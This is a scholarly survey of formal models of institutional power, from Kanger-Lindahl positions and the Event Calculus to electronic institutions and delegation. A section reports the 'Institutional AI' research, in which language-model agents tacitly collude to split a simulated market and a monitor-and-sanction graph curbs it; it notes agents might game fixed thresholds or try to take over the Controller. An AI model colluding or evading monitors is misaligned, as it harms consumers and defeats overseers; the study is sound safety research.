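Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl's theory of normative positions is the most thorough attempt to classify relations between people using only obligation, permission and the operator E<sub>x</sub>. Sergot explains the method in Gabbay and colleagues. Given a state of affairs F, an agent can bring about F, bring about its opposite, or do neither. The rules may permit or forbid each of these, but they can't forbid all three, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 positions.

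The number of types of relation grows quickly with two agents. Kanger found 26 where Hohfeld had four. Lindahl's finer method gives 35, or 127 if it includes duties that fall on two people jointly, such as a duty that one or the other sign. Sergot reaches 255 by also distinguishing whether F holds when neither agent has brought it about.

None of the 255 positions determines whether a signature binds the employer. If the rules leave both the head and the clerk free to sign the form, to make sure it stays unsigned, or to leave it alone, the two occupy the same position, but only the head's signature creates a debt. The spending freeze changes the head's position without affecting her power.

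Kanger's formula for "power", applied to the debt itself, is PE<sub>h</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid. It fails for a head who is forbidden to create debts, just as it did for the priest under a ban. It also attributes power to the clerk if nobody has forbidden her to create debts, because she is then permitted to create them even though she has no way of doing so.

Sergot's list of what the theory leaves out includes power and the counterparty, the person to whom somebody owes a duty. The formula OE<sub>e</sub>paid also leaves out the counterparty, since it does not specify that the employer owes the payment to the supplier, who might want to waive it.

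### Formal versions of Hohfeld's powers

Hohfeld put power in a separate scheme from duties. The opposite of a power is a "disability", and when one party has a disability, the other has an "immunity". In the purchase case, the head has a power over the employer, who has the matching liability. The clerk has a disability, so the employer is immune from being bound by her.

Markovich's formal definition of power makes the second party explicit. As Sileno and colleagues summarize it, party p has a power over party q when some behaviour of p has legal consequences for a normative relation involving q. The definition uses an operator for legal necessity and treats power as a potential, so p need not have exercised it. Because it always includes q, it is closer to Hohfeld's account than Jones and Sergot's formula is, where q appears only if the modeller mentions q in the effect.

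Giovanni Sileno and Matteo Pascucci instead define power in terms of ability. In *Disentangling Deontic Positions and Abilities* (2020), they conclude that a model of delegation needs concepts of power as well as of duty and permission. In later work, they distinguish notions of power centred on change, on outcomes and on force, and arrange them in diagrams of opposition showing which statements imply or contradict one another.

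These definitions do not explain why an institution would create a power. Sileno and colleagues address that question in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, which appeared in 2023. They model an institution as if it were a single agent whose desires correspond to duties and prohibitions and whose abilities correspond to powers. Suppose the institution desires some condition C that does not yet hold. Their rules include the following:

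- If action A would bring about C, the institution desires A.
- If no available action would bring about C, but B would create the ability to do so, the institution desires B.
- If A would bring about C, but B would remove that ability, the institution desires that B not happen.

The forty rules differ in whether C is desired or undesired, whether it already holds, and what the available actions do. The researchers implemented them as a logic program and tried it on a person x who is free to marry or not. If an authority can give x the power to marry, the program derives that the authority should do so. If x and another person, y, can each bring about x's marriage, the program derives that y is forbidden to do so, as one would hope.

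Unfortunately, it also forbids x. The rules cannot distinguish legitimate actors from illegitimate ones, and the researchers leave that extension to future work. The institution's desires are also taken as given. By the same reasoning, a cartel that desires high prices would desire whatever powers help keep them high.

### Powers over powers

Somebody had to appoint h head of department. Jones and colleagues point out that officials often have the power to appoint people to roles that carry their own powers, or to create and change laws. Powers that create, transfer or remove other powers are called second-order powers. To represent them, a formalism must allow a power to be the effect of an action.

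Sileno and colleagues do this by nesting. They write causes<sup>+</sup>(A, C) for the condition that A would bring about C, and causes<sup>−</sup>(A, C) for the condition that A would prevent C. Since each expression describes a condition, it can itself go in the place of C. Let A be the head's signature and C the employer's debt:

| Expression | Effect of B on the head's power | Example of B |
|---|---|---|
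| causes<sup>+</sup>(B, causes<sup>+</sup>(A, C)) | Creates it | The dean's letter of appointment |
| causes<sup>+</sup>(B, neg(causes<sup>+</sup>(A, C))) | Removes it | A letter of dismissal |
| causes<sup>−</sup>(B, causes<sup>+</sup>(A, C)) | Prevents its creation | A veto on the appointment |
| causes<sup>−</sup>(B, neg(causes<sup>+</sup>(A, C))) | Prevents its removal | A grant of tenure as head |

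The nesting could continue to powers over second-order powers, but the researchers stop at two levels. Their framework also does not represent time, although it matters a great deal whether the head signed before or after her dismissal.

Herzig and colleagues' logic represents such changes step by step, but only when they are changes in who holds a role. The dean's letter can count as making h head, and after that h's signature binds the employer. A later letter can count as removing her, or as replacing her with someone else. No action can change a counts-as rule. If the board wants clerks' signatures to bind the employer for small orders, the modeller must have included a role with that power from the start, so that the board can appoint clerks to it. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the making and repeal of counts-as rules to future work. They also want to represent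 new institutional concepts, such as the euro. Before the currency existed, a sentence about somebody's fifty-euro note had no truth value.

Jones and Sergot's system has a similar difficulty. It can handle an appointment, because the dean's letter can make D<sub>s</sub>head(h) true, and the rule for heads then applies to h. But suppose the board's vote counts as creating a new rule, E<sub>c</sub>signed ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>c</sub>OE<sub>e</sub>paid. Detachment shows only that this rule is official, with D<sub>s</sub> in front of it. Deriving a debt from the clerk's signature requires the rule itself, and no axiom leads from D<sub>s</sub>(A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B) to A ⇒<sub>s</sub> B, so a modeller who wants legislation to take effect has to add that step. Dismissals are also a problem, because if the appointment and the dismissal are both on record, it is official that h is head and official that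 she is not, which axiom D rules out. The formulas therefore need dates, or some other way for a later act to replace an earlier one.

Even with these additions, the dean's power to appoint must come from somewhere. A modeller can add the act that made her dean, and the act that empowered whoever performed it, but a finite chain must begin with a power that no act in the model conferred. In Herzig and colleagues' logic, this root authority is a role that somebody already holds in the initial state, and the derivations work the same way whoever holds it.

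## Specifications a computer can run: power in the Event Calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the Event Calculus in 1986. Its user records what happened and when, and writes rules for what each kind of event changes. A program then works out what is true at any later moment. Because every act has a date, a dean's letter of dismissal can override an earlier letter of appointment.

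Facts that can change over time are called fluents. A fluent F has a value V, written F = V, as in "meeting = open". Once a fluent has a value, it keeps that value until some event changes it, so nobody has to restate every minute that the meeting is still open. The main predicates are:

- **happens(Act, T):** the act occurs at time T.
- **initially(F = V):** F has the value V at time 0.
- **initiates(Act, F = V, T):** if the act occurs at T, F has the value V afterwards.
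- **terminates(Act, F = V, T):** if the act occurs at T, F stops having the value V.
- **holdsAt(F = V, T):** F has the value V at time T.

Given the designer's rules and a list of events, the program answers queries about holdsAt. In the version that Artikis and colleagues use, F = V holds at time T if and only if V was the initial value or an earlier event initiated it, and no event terminated it between then and T. Giving a fluent a new value terminates its old one, but the old value still holds at the instant of the event, and the new value holds only afterwards.

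### Four levels of rules

Artikis and colleagues divide the rules of an open society into four levels:

1. what agents are physically capable of doing;
2. what institutional powers they have;
3. what they are permitted, forbidden and obliged to do;
4. what sanctions follow when they do something forbidden or neglect an obligation.

At the second level, "x made a bid" means only that x signalled a bid, and the word "valid" marks a bid that x had the power to make. They concede that the word is not ideal, because terms such as "valid" and "out of order" already have specific meanings in some settings.

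All four levels refer only to behaviour that others can observe. Outsiders cannot inspect how an agent in an open society works, so if a rule made insincere bids void, the auctioneer could not tell which bids were valid. Artikis and Pitt therefore ask, for each approach they survey in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, whether an outsider could check that an agent is following the rules.

They also ask whether each approach represents institutional power. The "social laws" of Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz contain only prohibitions, which is enough for robots moving around a grid, where nearly all the relevant facts are brute ones. Fox and colleagues, who model business organisations, have a concept of "empowerment", but they use it sometimes to mean that an agent can create a contract and sometimes only that nobody will penalise the agent for acting.

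### Closing a meeting with a mallet

Artikis and colleagues describe the chair's mallet only in words, but the same style of rule can express it. Suppose Ann chairs a meeting, Ben is an ordinary member, and everyone in the room can reach the mallet. The arrow below means "if", the commas mean "and", and A and T stand for any agent and any time.

```
initially( chair = ann )
initially( meeting = open )

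(1) holdsAt( pow(A, close) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( chair = A, T ),
        holdsAt( meeting = open, T )

(2) initiates( bang(A), meeting = closed, T ) ←
        holdsAt( pow(A, close) = true, T )

(3) holdsAt( per(A, bang) = true, T ) ←
        holdsAt( chair = A, T )

(4) initiates( bang(A), reprimanded(A) = true, T ) ←
        not holdsAt( per(A, bang) = true, T )
```

Rule 1 gives the chair the power to close an open meeting. Under rule 2, the counts-as rule, banging the mallet closes the meeting if the person banging it has that power. Rule 3 permits only the chair to bang the mallet, and under rule 4 anyone else who bangs it is reprimanded. Ben bangs the mallet at time 3, and Ann bangs it at times 5 and 8. The table lists the facts that hold at each time.

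| Time | Event | Meeting | Ann has the power to close it? | Ben reprimanded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ben bangs the mallet | Open | Yes | No |
| 4 | None | Open | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Ann bangs the mallet | Open | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | None | Closed | No | Yes |
| 8 | Ann bangs the mallet again | Closed | No | Yes |
| 9 | None | Closed | No | Yes |

At time 3, Ben is not the chair, so rule 1 gives him no power, rule 2 does not apply and the meeting stays open. He also has no permission, and from time 4 he has a reprimand. At time 5, the program searches for an earlier event that ended "meeting = open" and finds none, so Ann has the power and her bang closes the meeting. Her power then ends, since rule 1 requires an open meeting. The timing convention matters here because if "meeting = open" had stopped holding at the instant of the bang, rule 2 would have depended on a power that Ann's own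 act had just removed.

Ann's second bang is void because there is no longer a meeting to close, but she is still permitted to bang the mallet, so nothing changes. If the members amended rule 3 to forbid the chair from banging the mallet before a vote, an early bang by Ann would be valid but forbidden. It would close the meeting, and she would get a reprimand.

The first line of the program sets the root authority. If it were "chair = ben", Ben, not Ann, could close the meeting.

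### The contract-net protocol

The main case study of Artikis and colleagues is the contract-net protocol, a standard procedure for handing out tasks by tender. In their version, a cartographer buys maps of oil deposits from explorers. The cartographer issues a call for proposals and the explorers bid. The cartographer can then award the task to one bidder, reject every bid, or issue another call to start a new round. The winner has to report its results, and then the cartographer has to pay. A clock sets a deadline for each stage.

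Any agent can physically send any message at any time, so the effect of a message depends on power. An explorer has the power to bid for a task if four conditions hold:

- the cartographer has sent it a valid call in the current round;
- the task is the one in the call or a related one;
- the deadline for bids has not passed;
- the explorer has not already made a valid bid in that round.

An agent has a power only if a rule gives it that power. A valid bid gives the cartographer the power to award the task to that bidder once the deadline has passed. Most powers in the protocol arise this way, from an agent's earlier use of a power, but the cartographer has the power to issue the first call from the start.

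Agents are permitted to do exactly what they have the power to do. After a valid award and a timeout, the winning explorer is obliged to report by a further deadline. If it misses that deadline, it is marked "sanctioned", but the mark carries no penalty.

In the sample run, one explorer bids on time and another just after the deadline. The late bid is void, so the cartographer gains no power to award that explorer the task. The cartographer then opens a second round and awards the task to the punctual explorer, which never reports. The reporting deadline ends the explorer's obligation and triggers the sanction at the same instant. Both rules can apply because the obligation still holds at the moment it ends, as with Ann's power to close the meeting.

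### Asking questions in C+

The same researchers also wrote the protocol in C+, an action language whose rules define a transition system. A transition system maps every state the society can be in and the events that lead from one state to the next. A program called the Causal Calculator translates the rules and a question into a propositional formula, then uses a solver to look for a way to make the formula true.

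With n explorers and at most r rounds, the longest possible run has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps. Artikis and colleagues tested a society with three explorers, two rounds and one task, which makes 22 steps. They asked questions of three kinds:

- **Prediction.** If all three explorers have bid and the deadline has passed, can the cartographer reject the first bid? It can. Afterwards it still has the power to award or reject the other two bids, but it can no longer issue a new call.
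- **Planning.** Can the society reach a state where an agent has a power that it is not permitted to use? Can an explorer be obliged to report on a task that it did not win in that round? The solver found no such state within 22 steps.
- **Postdiction.** Suppose the cartographer is permitted to send the third explorer a call and, one step later, can award the task to the first explorer. What was true at the start? The first explorer had already made a valid bid, and the step in between was the deadline for bids.

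No run is longer than 22 steps, so the failed searches prove both properties for a society of this size. The researchers also proved them by hand for two or more participants. Neither result is surprising, because the first follows directly from the rule that an agent is permitted to do whatever it has the power to do, and the second follows from a condition in the rule for reporting. Such checks are more useful when a specification has so many interacting rules that nobody can see all their consequences by reading them.

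The Event Calculus program handles only the prediction questions, but it is much faster on them than the Causal Calculator. It scaled better as participants and rounds were added, and it was fast enough to inform agents of their powers while the protocol ran. The Causal Calculator was too slow for that, mainly because it has to recompile the rules when an agent joins or a new task appears. It also computes a complete description of every state, even for a query about a single power. Another drawback is that what can happen next in a transition system depends only on the present state. The C+ version therefore has to carry a record of past bids from state to state, whereas the Event Calculus version can look them up in the list of events.

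C+ has no connective for "counts as". Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, added one that relates actions and used it to define power. An agent X has the power to do α if "X signals α" counts as "X does α". In his example, ten-year-old Jeremy signals an offer to sell his father's car to Alex but does not make one, because he lacks the legal capacity to sell the car. It still makes sense for his father to forbid him to signal such offers, even though they would be void.

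A prohibition on an institutional fact can also imply a prohibition on the physical act that brings it about. Suppose a child's birth counts as acquiring citizenship if either parent is a citizen, and the republic does not permit the children of Adam and Eve to be citizens. If Adam is a citizen, it follows in Sergot's language that the birth of their child is not permitted. But a ban on the birth would not imply a ban on citizenship, because the child might acquire citizenship by naturalization.

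### NetBill, where sanctions remove powers

In the contract-net study, power and permission always coincide. Artikis and Sergot separate the two in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, using a version of NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. Merchants quote prices, consumers accept the quotes, and an intermediary exchanges the money for the goods.

A merchant is permitted to send a consumer a quote if the consumer has asked for one, or if the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. The designers give two alternative rules for the power to quote. Under one, a merchant can quote to any consumer. Under the other, it can quote only to consumers who have asked. The choice determines what happens to an unsolicited quote:

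| Who can receive a valid quote? | Fewer than ten unsolicited quotes so far | Ten or more so far |
|---|---|---|
| Any consumer | Valid and permitted | Valid but forbidden: the consumer can accept it, and the merchant pays a fine |
| Only consumers who have asked | Void but permitted: the quote is only an advertisement | Void and forbidden: the merchant pays a fine |

A fine does not deter a merchant that has no money to pay it. The designers therefore add a rule that a merchant loses the power to send quotes at all when its count of unsolicited quotes to one consumer reaches a hundred, and regains it when the count falls. During the suspension, any further quotes the merchant sends have no effect, and nobody needs to collect a payment.

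Consumers have the power to accept any quote that has not expired, but are permitted to accept only quotes they can afford. In the sample run, one agent accepts a quote of 23 for a book it can't afford. This still creates a contract and an obligation to pay. The agent then tries to resign as a consumer, but the resignation is void because the debt is outstanding. It sends 13 instead of 23, which does not discharge the debt, and at the deadline it loses the role of consumer and all the powers of that role. If it had been able to afford the book when it accepted the quote, the penalty for not paying would have been a temporary suspension.

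### Powers to grant powers

Artikis and colleagues write new rules for each protocol. In *Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus*, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) wanted general rules that designers could reuse for auctions, companies and other institutions. Agents change institutional facts by sending declarations, such as "the auction is open". A declaration counts as the act it declares if the sender has the power to perform that act and the context is right, for example because the opening time has passed.

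Two of the acts an agent can declare are Empower and Disempower, which give a power to another agent or take one away. Performing these acts also requires a power, so Fornara and Colombetti require the designer to list the powers that hold at time 0, "to avoid infinite chains of empowerments". They also introduce a special agent, the interaction system, which starts with the power to assign every role and every power. The designer stipulates that this agent is the root authority.

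Sanctions can also create powers. For example, if a boss fails to pay an employee on time, the boss becomes obliged to pay 10% more by a later date, and an enforcing agent gains the power to lower the boss's reputation score. The enforcer need not use this power unless another norm obliges it to.

Artikis and Sergot object that this treatment of power is unclear. Some messages, including those that cancel a commitment, take effect without any test of the sender's power, and an agent with the power to assign any role achieves nothing by assigning one that does not exist. Making the role's existence a condition of the power easily fixes the second problem. The first is harder to dismiss, because if some institutional acts need no power, the list of who holds which power no longer determines who can change what.

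### InstAL and eFLINT

Other languages serve a similar purpose without the Event Calculus. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) lists several that use rules or logic programming, including InstAL, by Julian Padget and colleagues. InstAL translates an institution's rules into answer set programming, in which a solver looks for every set of facts that can hold together under the rules. Each answer is one possible history of the institution, so a designer can ask for all the histories in which, for example, an auction ends without a winner. As in the counts-as logics, an observed event can generate an institutional event, but only if the institution currently empowers it.

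van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, introduced a language for laws, contracts and company policies. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, review what became of it. Eleven software systems have used eFLINT to check compliance, one of them an operational service that an industrial partner maintains. According to ECOOP (2025), a programming conference, the language now has a formal definition as a translation into logic programming.

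The review's running example is again an auction. Raising a hand is a physical action that "synchronises" with the institutional action of placing a bid if the person is a registered bidder and an object is on display. If a bystander raises a hand, the actions do not synchronise, so no bid is placed, as in the work of Artikis and colleagues.

An institutional action performed directly gives a different result. If somebody who is not the auctioneer ends the bidding, eFLINT reports a violation, but the action still takes effect and the highest bidder now has a duty to pay. For Artikis and colleagues, the same act would be void. eFLINT's treatment suits an auditor reviewing last year's transactions, who needs to know what people did and which rules they broke. Treating the act as void suits an auctioneer, who needs to know which bids stand. A designer can make such acts void in eFLINT by attaching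 a condition to the effect itself, but has to remember to do so.

### What the programs take as given

Somebody has to write the rules by hand. Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that interpreting a law and deciding whether the facts of a case fit its terms are subjective steps that people may dispute in court. Only the assessment after those steps is automatic. Translating even a short description into code is error-prone. In the review's auction, the code raises the price by 20 with each bid, so the winner owes 180 for a watch, but the accompanying text describes steps of 10 and a debt of 140. The Event Calculus specifications above also fix their rules before the system starts, although later work lets agents change the rules while it runs.

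Answering simple questions takes less computation than one might expect. In *Initial Steps Towards Run-Time Support for Norm-Governed Systems*, Urovi, Bromuri and colleagues measured how long an Event Calculus program took to decide whether an act was possible and permitted. In their tests, up to 50 agents moved coloured packets around a 40-by-40 grid. The time per question grew linearly with the number of recorded events. With more than about 500 events, splitting the grid between two programs made the answers considerably faster, but splitting it between four did not speed them up further, because agents kept crossing from one part to another. The tests did not cover questions about institutional power. Proving properties of a specification is harder, and Artikis and Sergot's program has no facilities for it.

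The more serious weakness is that the program accepts its list of events as true. In NetBill, this is so whether each participant computes the current powers with its own copy of the program or relies on a trusted third party. The designers also assume that the intermediary always does its duty. The program treats an event missing from the list as one that never happened, so an official whose dismissal nobody recorded keeps all her powers. A clerk who can edit the list can remove or appoint a chair without having the power to do either.

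## Electronic institutions: blocking acts or punishing them

Agents in an electronic institution can communicate with one another only through its software, so the software has a complete record of what they said, whereas an Event Calculus program must be given its list of events. The software can also refuse to deliver a message that breaks the rules.

Pablo Noriega laid the foundations for electronic institutions in 1997, using a fish market as his model. Later theses added a fuller formal model and software tools (García-Camino 2010, *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*).

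### Roles, scenes and paths

A designer starts with roles, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer. The rules refer to roles because agents may join or leave at any time, and the designer can't know which ones will take part.

The agents and the institution also need a shared language. It gives the agents common words for the things they trade, and it lets the institution write conditions on messages and update its records afterwards. Agents can act only by sending messages. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, uses correspondence chess to show that this is less restrictive than it sounds, since a player moves a piece by announcing the move.

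The conversations take place in scenes, which are meetings with a fixed protocol that the designer draws as a graph. Each node is a stage of the conversation, and each arrow is labelled with the message or time-out that leads to the next stage. An arrow can also have a condition, for instance that a bid must be higher than the one before. The designer has to specify where each role can enter and leave. If the designer of an auction gives buyers an exit but forgets the auctioneer, the auctioneer can never leave. D'Inverno and colleagues show how to catch this error by checking the graph.

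Paths connect the scenes and determine who can go where. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a market where traders first gather in a meeting room. When enough of them want to trade the same commodity, a trade manager opens a trade room, and each trader becomes a buyer or a seller on the way in. Some junctions between scenes let an agent choose where to go next, while others make agents wait for each other.

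Finally, normative rules create obligations that carry over from one scene to another. Such a rule has the form "if these messages have been sent, those other messages have not been sent, and these conditions hold, then this agent is obliged to send that message". For example, a buyer who accepts an offer becomes obliged to pay.

### One bid through AMELI

AMELI is the software that runs these institutions. It reads the designer's specification from a file, so the same program can run a fish market or a university. An institution manager admits agents, a transition manager controls each junction, and a scene manager runs each scene. Every participant has a "governor", software that passes messages between the participant and the institution.

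Suppose a buyer called BIGWire wants to bid for 10 units at 18 euros each:

1. BIGWire asks its governor to say this in the trade room. The governor can refuse a malformed request at once.
2. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager.
3. The scene manager checks that the bid matches an arrow leading out of the current stage, and that it meets any condition on that arrow.
4. If it does, the scene manager updates the scene and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is addressed to, which pass it on.
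5. BIGWire's governor reports that the bid succeeded.

In the run that Esteva and colleagues show, BIGWire bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The bid violated a condition, so the scene manager rejected it and the other traders never received it. The governor told BIGWire that the bid had failed. In the systems of Artikis and colleagues, the other bidders may still hear a void bid and learn something from it.

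Each governor also tracks its own agent's obligations. García-Camino points out that a governor cannot observe what other agents are doing, so it cannot enforce a rule against two agents acting at the same time. A single rule engine for the whole institution could enforce such a rule, but it might become a bottleneck in a large system.

Other models start from the organization instead of the conversation. MOISE assigns each role a set of missions, which list the goals, plans, actions and resources open to whoever holds the role. MOISE gives agents no choice about obligatory missions, but its successor, MOISE+, lets them disobey. Agents in MOISE+ also interact directly or through shared objects, without a central intermediary for their messages. OperA separates the organization's structure from the agreements under which particular agents take on roles, and from the interactions that follow.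 García-Camino finds OperA close to electronic institutions because it also has scenes, roles, a shared vocabulary and norms.

### Regimentation and sanctions

Regimentation means building a system so that agents cannot perform forbidden or void acts. The alternative is to let them act, watch what they do and punish violations. AMELI regiments the conversation, but García-Camino counts electronic institutions among the first models that are not based on regimentation. Both descriptions are partly true, because AMELI can stop a buyer from sending a message but can't make the buyer send one. A buyer who owes money may therefore not pay. Even if the designer made payment the only way out of the trade room, the buyer could stay there and say nothing.

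d'Inverno and colleagues list three arguments for rules that agents can break. One is that real legal systems work this way, and regulated software may have to take over their functions. Another is that an agent's autonomy is pointless if it can't choose to disobey. This seems weak to me as an argument against regimentation, because a chess player who can't move a rook diagonally still has plenty of choices. The best argument is that breaking a rule sometimes serves the overall goal. Suppose a fish market closes at noon and a boat arrives at five past with a catch that won't keep. Under a system of fines, the seller could trade late and pay. If the software blocks late offers, the fish rots.

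Sanctions require someone to detect the violation. D'Inverno and colleagues note that an institution that can observe only some misconduct may need agents with policing roles and a procedure for assigning blame. The offender also has to care about the penalty. García-Camino observes that software agents cannot feel fear but can take the cost of a fine into account.

Blocking an act and punishing it differ under an old definition of obligation. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen explain in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) that the logician Anderson proposed that p is obligatory if its falsity necessarily leads to a sanction S, or O(p) = □(¬p → S), where □ means "necessarily". If software makes it impossible for p to be false, the formula is true whatever S is. A perfectly regimented rule is therefore obligatory only in the trivial sense that any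 necessary truth is, such as two and two making four.

### What blocking does to the concept of power

If the software blocks every void act, an agent in the system can perform an institutional act only if it has the power to do so. If the software also allows every valid act, ability and institutional power coincide. Such a system has no equivalent of the bystander who can bang the mallet but cannot close the meeting, because the software blocks the bang. If the software blocks forbidden acts too, permission coincides with ability and power. There is then no equivalent of the priest who marries a couple against his bishop's orders, because the designer must either allow the ceremony or block it.

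Access control makes the same reduction when it treats a permission as a power. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues call this a common simplification and object that it does not separate the material side of power from the institutional side (*Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, COINE workshop, 2026).

The difference reappears when the software fails. If the designer forgot the condition that a bid must be for at least one unit, BIGWire's bid for 0 units would go through, and the other traders would act on it. To call this an error, one needs to know which bids the market's rules empower a buyer to make, independently of what the software accepts. The same is true if an intruder replaces the specification file. AMELI would run the new rules just as it ran the old ones, and its checks would not show that the intruder had no power to change them. *Infrastructures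 to engineer open environments as electronic institutions* (de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues) surveys a peer-to-peer version of AMELI. Control of the machines becomes a wider problem if participants' own computers run parts of the institution, as they might in that version.

Violations can also happen outside the system, where the software cannot block them. A seller whose offer was valid can deliver rotten fish, and two buyers can agree by telephone not to bid against each other. Every message the buyers send to the software may be valid, so there is no single act to block, and a regulator has to look for a pattern and punish it.

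### A governance graph for language models

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea of an electronic institution in AI safety research by proposing to govern agents built on large language models from the outside. The paper argues that training may leave a model with goals its developers did not intend, that a capable model may treat written safety rules as non-binding, and that agents that behave well individually may still collude. Its remedy is a "governance graph", which defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how the institution records and reviews evidence.

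In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such a graph on simulated firms. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", with paths back for good behaviour. A program called the Oracle searches public market data for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no language model. Another program, the Controller, then issues warnings, fines or suspensions. It can make only the moves in the published graph, and it records each one in an append-only log. The Controller is therefore regimented, while the firms can still collude and face sanctions.

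The researchers write their rules in a version of Crawford and Ostrom's "grammar of institutions". Their main rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently, and a firm that breaks it moves from "active" to "warning". Marino and colleagues point out that the original grammar does not mention power. The rule works without the concept because any quantity within a firm's capacity is a valid choice.

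### The Cournot experiment

In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment had two firms and two products. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models acting as the firms divide the market, each specializing in one product, even though they can't communicate and nobody has told them to collude.

A simplified example shows why this is profitable. Suppose each product's price is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it the firms make. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each earns about $722 a round, and both products sell for about $63. If they collude and each makes only its cheaper product, each earns $900 a round, about $178 more, and the price rises to $70.

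Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring it:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. In the example, 35% of $900 is $315, so if each round is considered separately, a fine with at least a 56% chance of being imposed would deter a firm that only cares about profit. Repeat offenders faced fines of 75% and then 100%.

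The researchers compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** the firms were told to maximize long-run profit, with no rule against collusion.
- **Constitutional:** the prompt also included a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored. Nobody enforced the ban. (This is unrelated to Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI.)
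- **Institutional:** the Oracle and Controller were active, and each round the firms received a notice of their status, any penalties and how to recover.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three mixed two models. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 per pairing.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialized. They compared both figures with the values expected under competition and assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example above, a complete division of the market would be tier 4 on either measure.

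| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution reduced the mean tier in all six pairings. The written ban was unreliable. It had little effect on average, but it lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok firms, while the mean rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini firms.

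Even with enforcement, the firms did not obey from the start. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. The lower profits under the institution are hard to interpret because they reflect both less collusion and the fines.

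### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that the whole package worked better than this particular written ban, but weaker evidence that the fines made the difference. The institutional notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities" and told them how many more clean rounds they needed to recover. No group of firms received these notices without the fines, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer and more frequent instructions. The researchers had also used preliminary runs to choose fines and credits that reduced severe collusion, while the constitution was a single fixed text. They fixed these settings before collecting any of the runs in the final comparison.

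The Oracle looked for market concentration and specialization, the same things the collusion tier measures. A firm could learn to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds and suggest testing the institution against deliberate attempts to find loopholes. They also propose trying it with more than two firms and letting the firms talk to each other. The experiment also leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors, which real markets have.

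The experiment also did not test institutional power. Both firms had the same role and decided only how much to produce and what notes to keep for later rounds. Neither could impersonate the other, alter the log or change the schedule of fines, so the experiment cannot show how the institution would respond to an agent that tried to take over the Controller instead of paying its fines.

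## Delegating authority and checking the chain

The firms in the Cournot experiment acted on their own behalf, but most people who sign contracts, move money or open patients' files do so for somebody else. Anyone who deals with them needs to know whether they have the power to do it.

Suppose Olga owns a company and Marc manages it for her. If she says she is "delegating" something to him, she could mean any of the following:

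- She asks him to get a supply contract signed by Friday. He now has a task, but his own signature on the contract would have no effect.
- She lets him read the company's contract files, which is a permission.
- She makes his signature binding on the company, which confers a power.
- She lets him appoint somebody else whose signature will bind the company. This confers a power to confer a power, one of the second-order powers that Sileno and colleagues represent by nesting.

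Olga can do the last without making Marc's own signature binding. In *Constrained Delegation*, Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi wanted a model that separates managing resources from having access to them, because existing accounts of delegation made that distinction hard to draw. A hospital, for example, may want its IT administrator to decide who can open patients' records without being able to open them herself. But if she can add her own name to the list, she can give herself access, so the rules also have to limit whom she can choose.

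### Declarative power, representation and mandate

Olga appoints Marc by declaring that he is appointed. Gelati and colleagues call the capacity to create duties, permissions and powers in this way "declarative power". Two members of that group, Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, write proc<sub>i</sub>A for "agent i proclaims that A". A proclamation is only an attempt, and it succeeds if the institution has a rule of this form:

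proc<sub>i</sub>A ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>i</sub>A

Under this kind of rule, if agent i proclaims A, that counts as i bringing A about. Anyone can proclaim that Marc is the manager, but the company has such a rule only for Olga.

Representation means acting in somebody else's name. Governatori and Rotolo give two forms of it, for a representative j and a principal i:

- **proc<sub>j</sub>(proc<sub>i</sub>A) ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>j</sub>(proc<sub>i</sub>A).** If j proclaims that i proclaims A, this counts as j's making i proclaim A.
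- **proc<sub>j</sub>(E<sub>i</sub>A) ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>j</sub>(E<sub>i</sub>A).** If j proclaims that i brings about A, this counts as j's making i bring about A.

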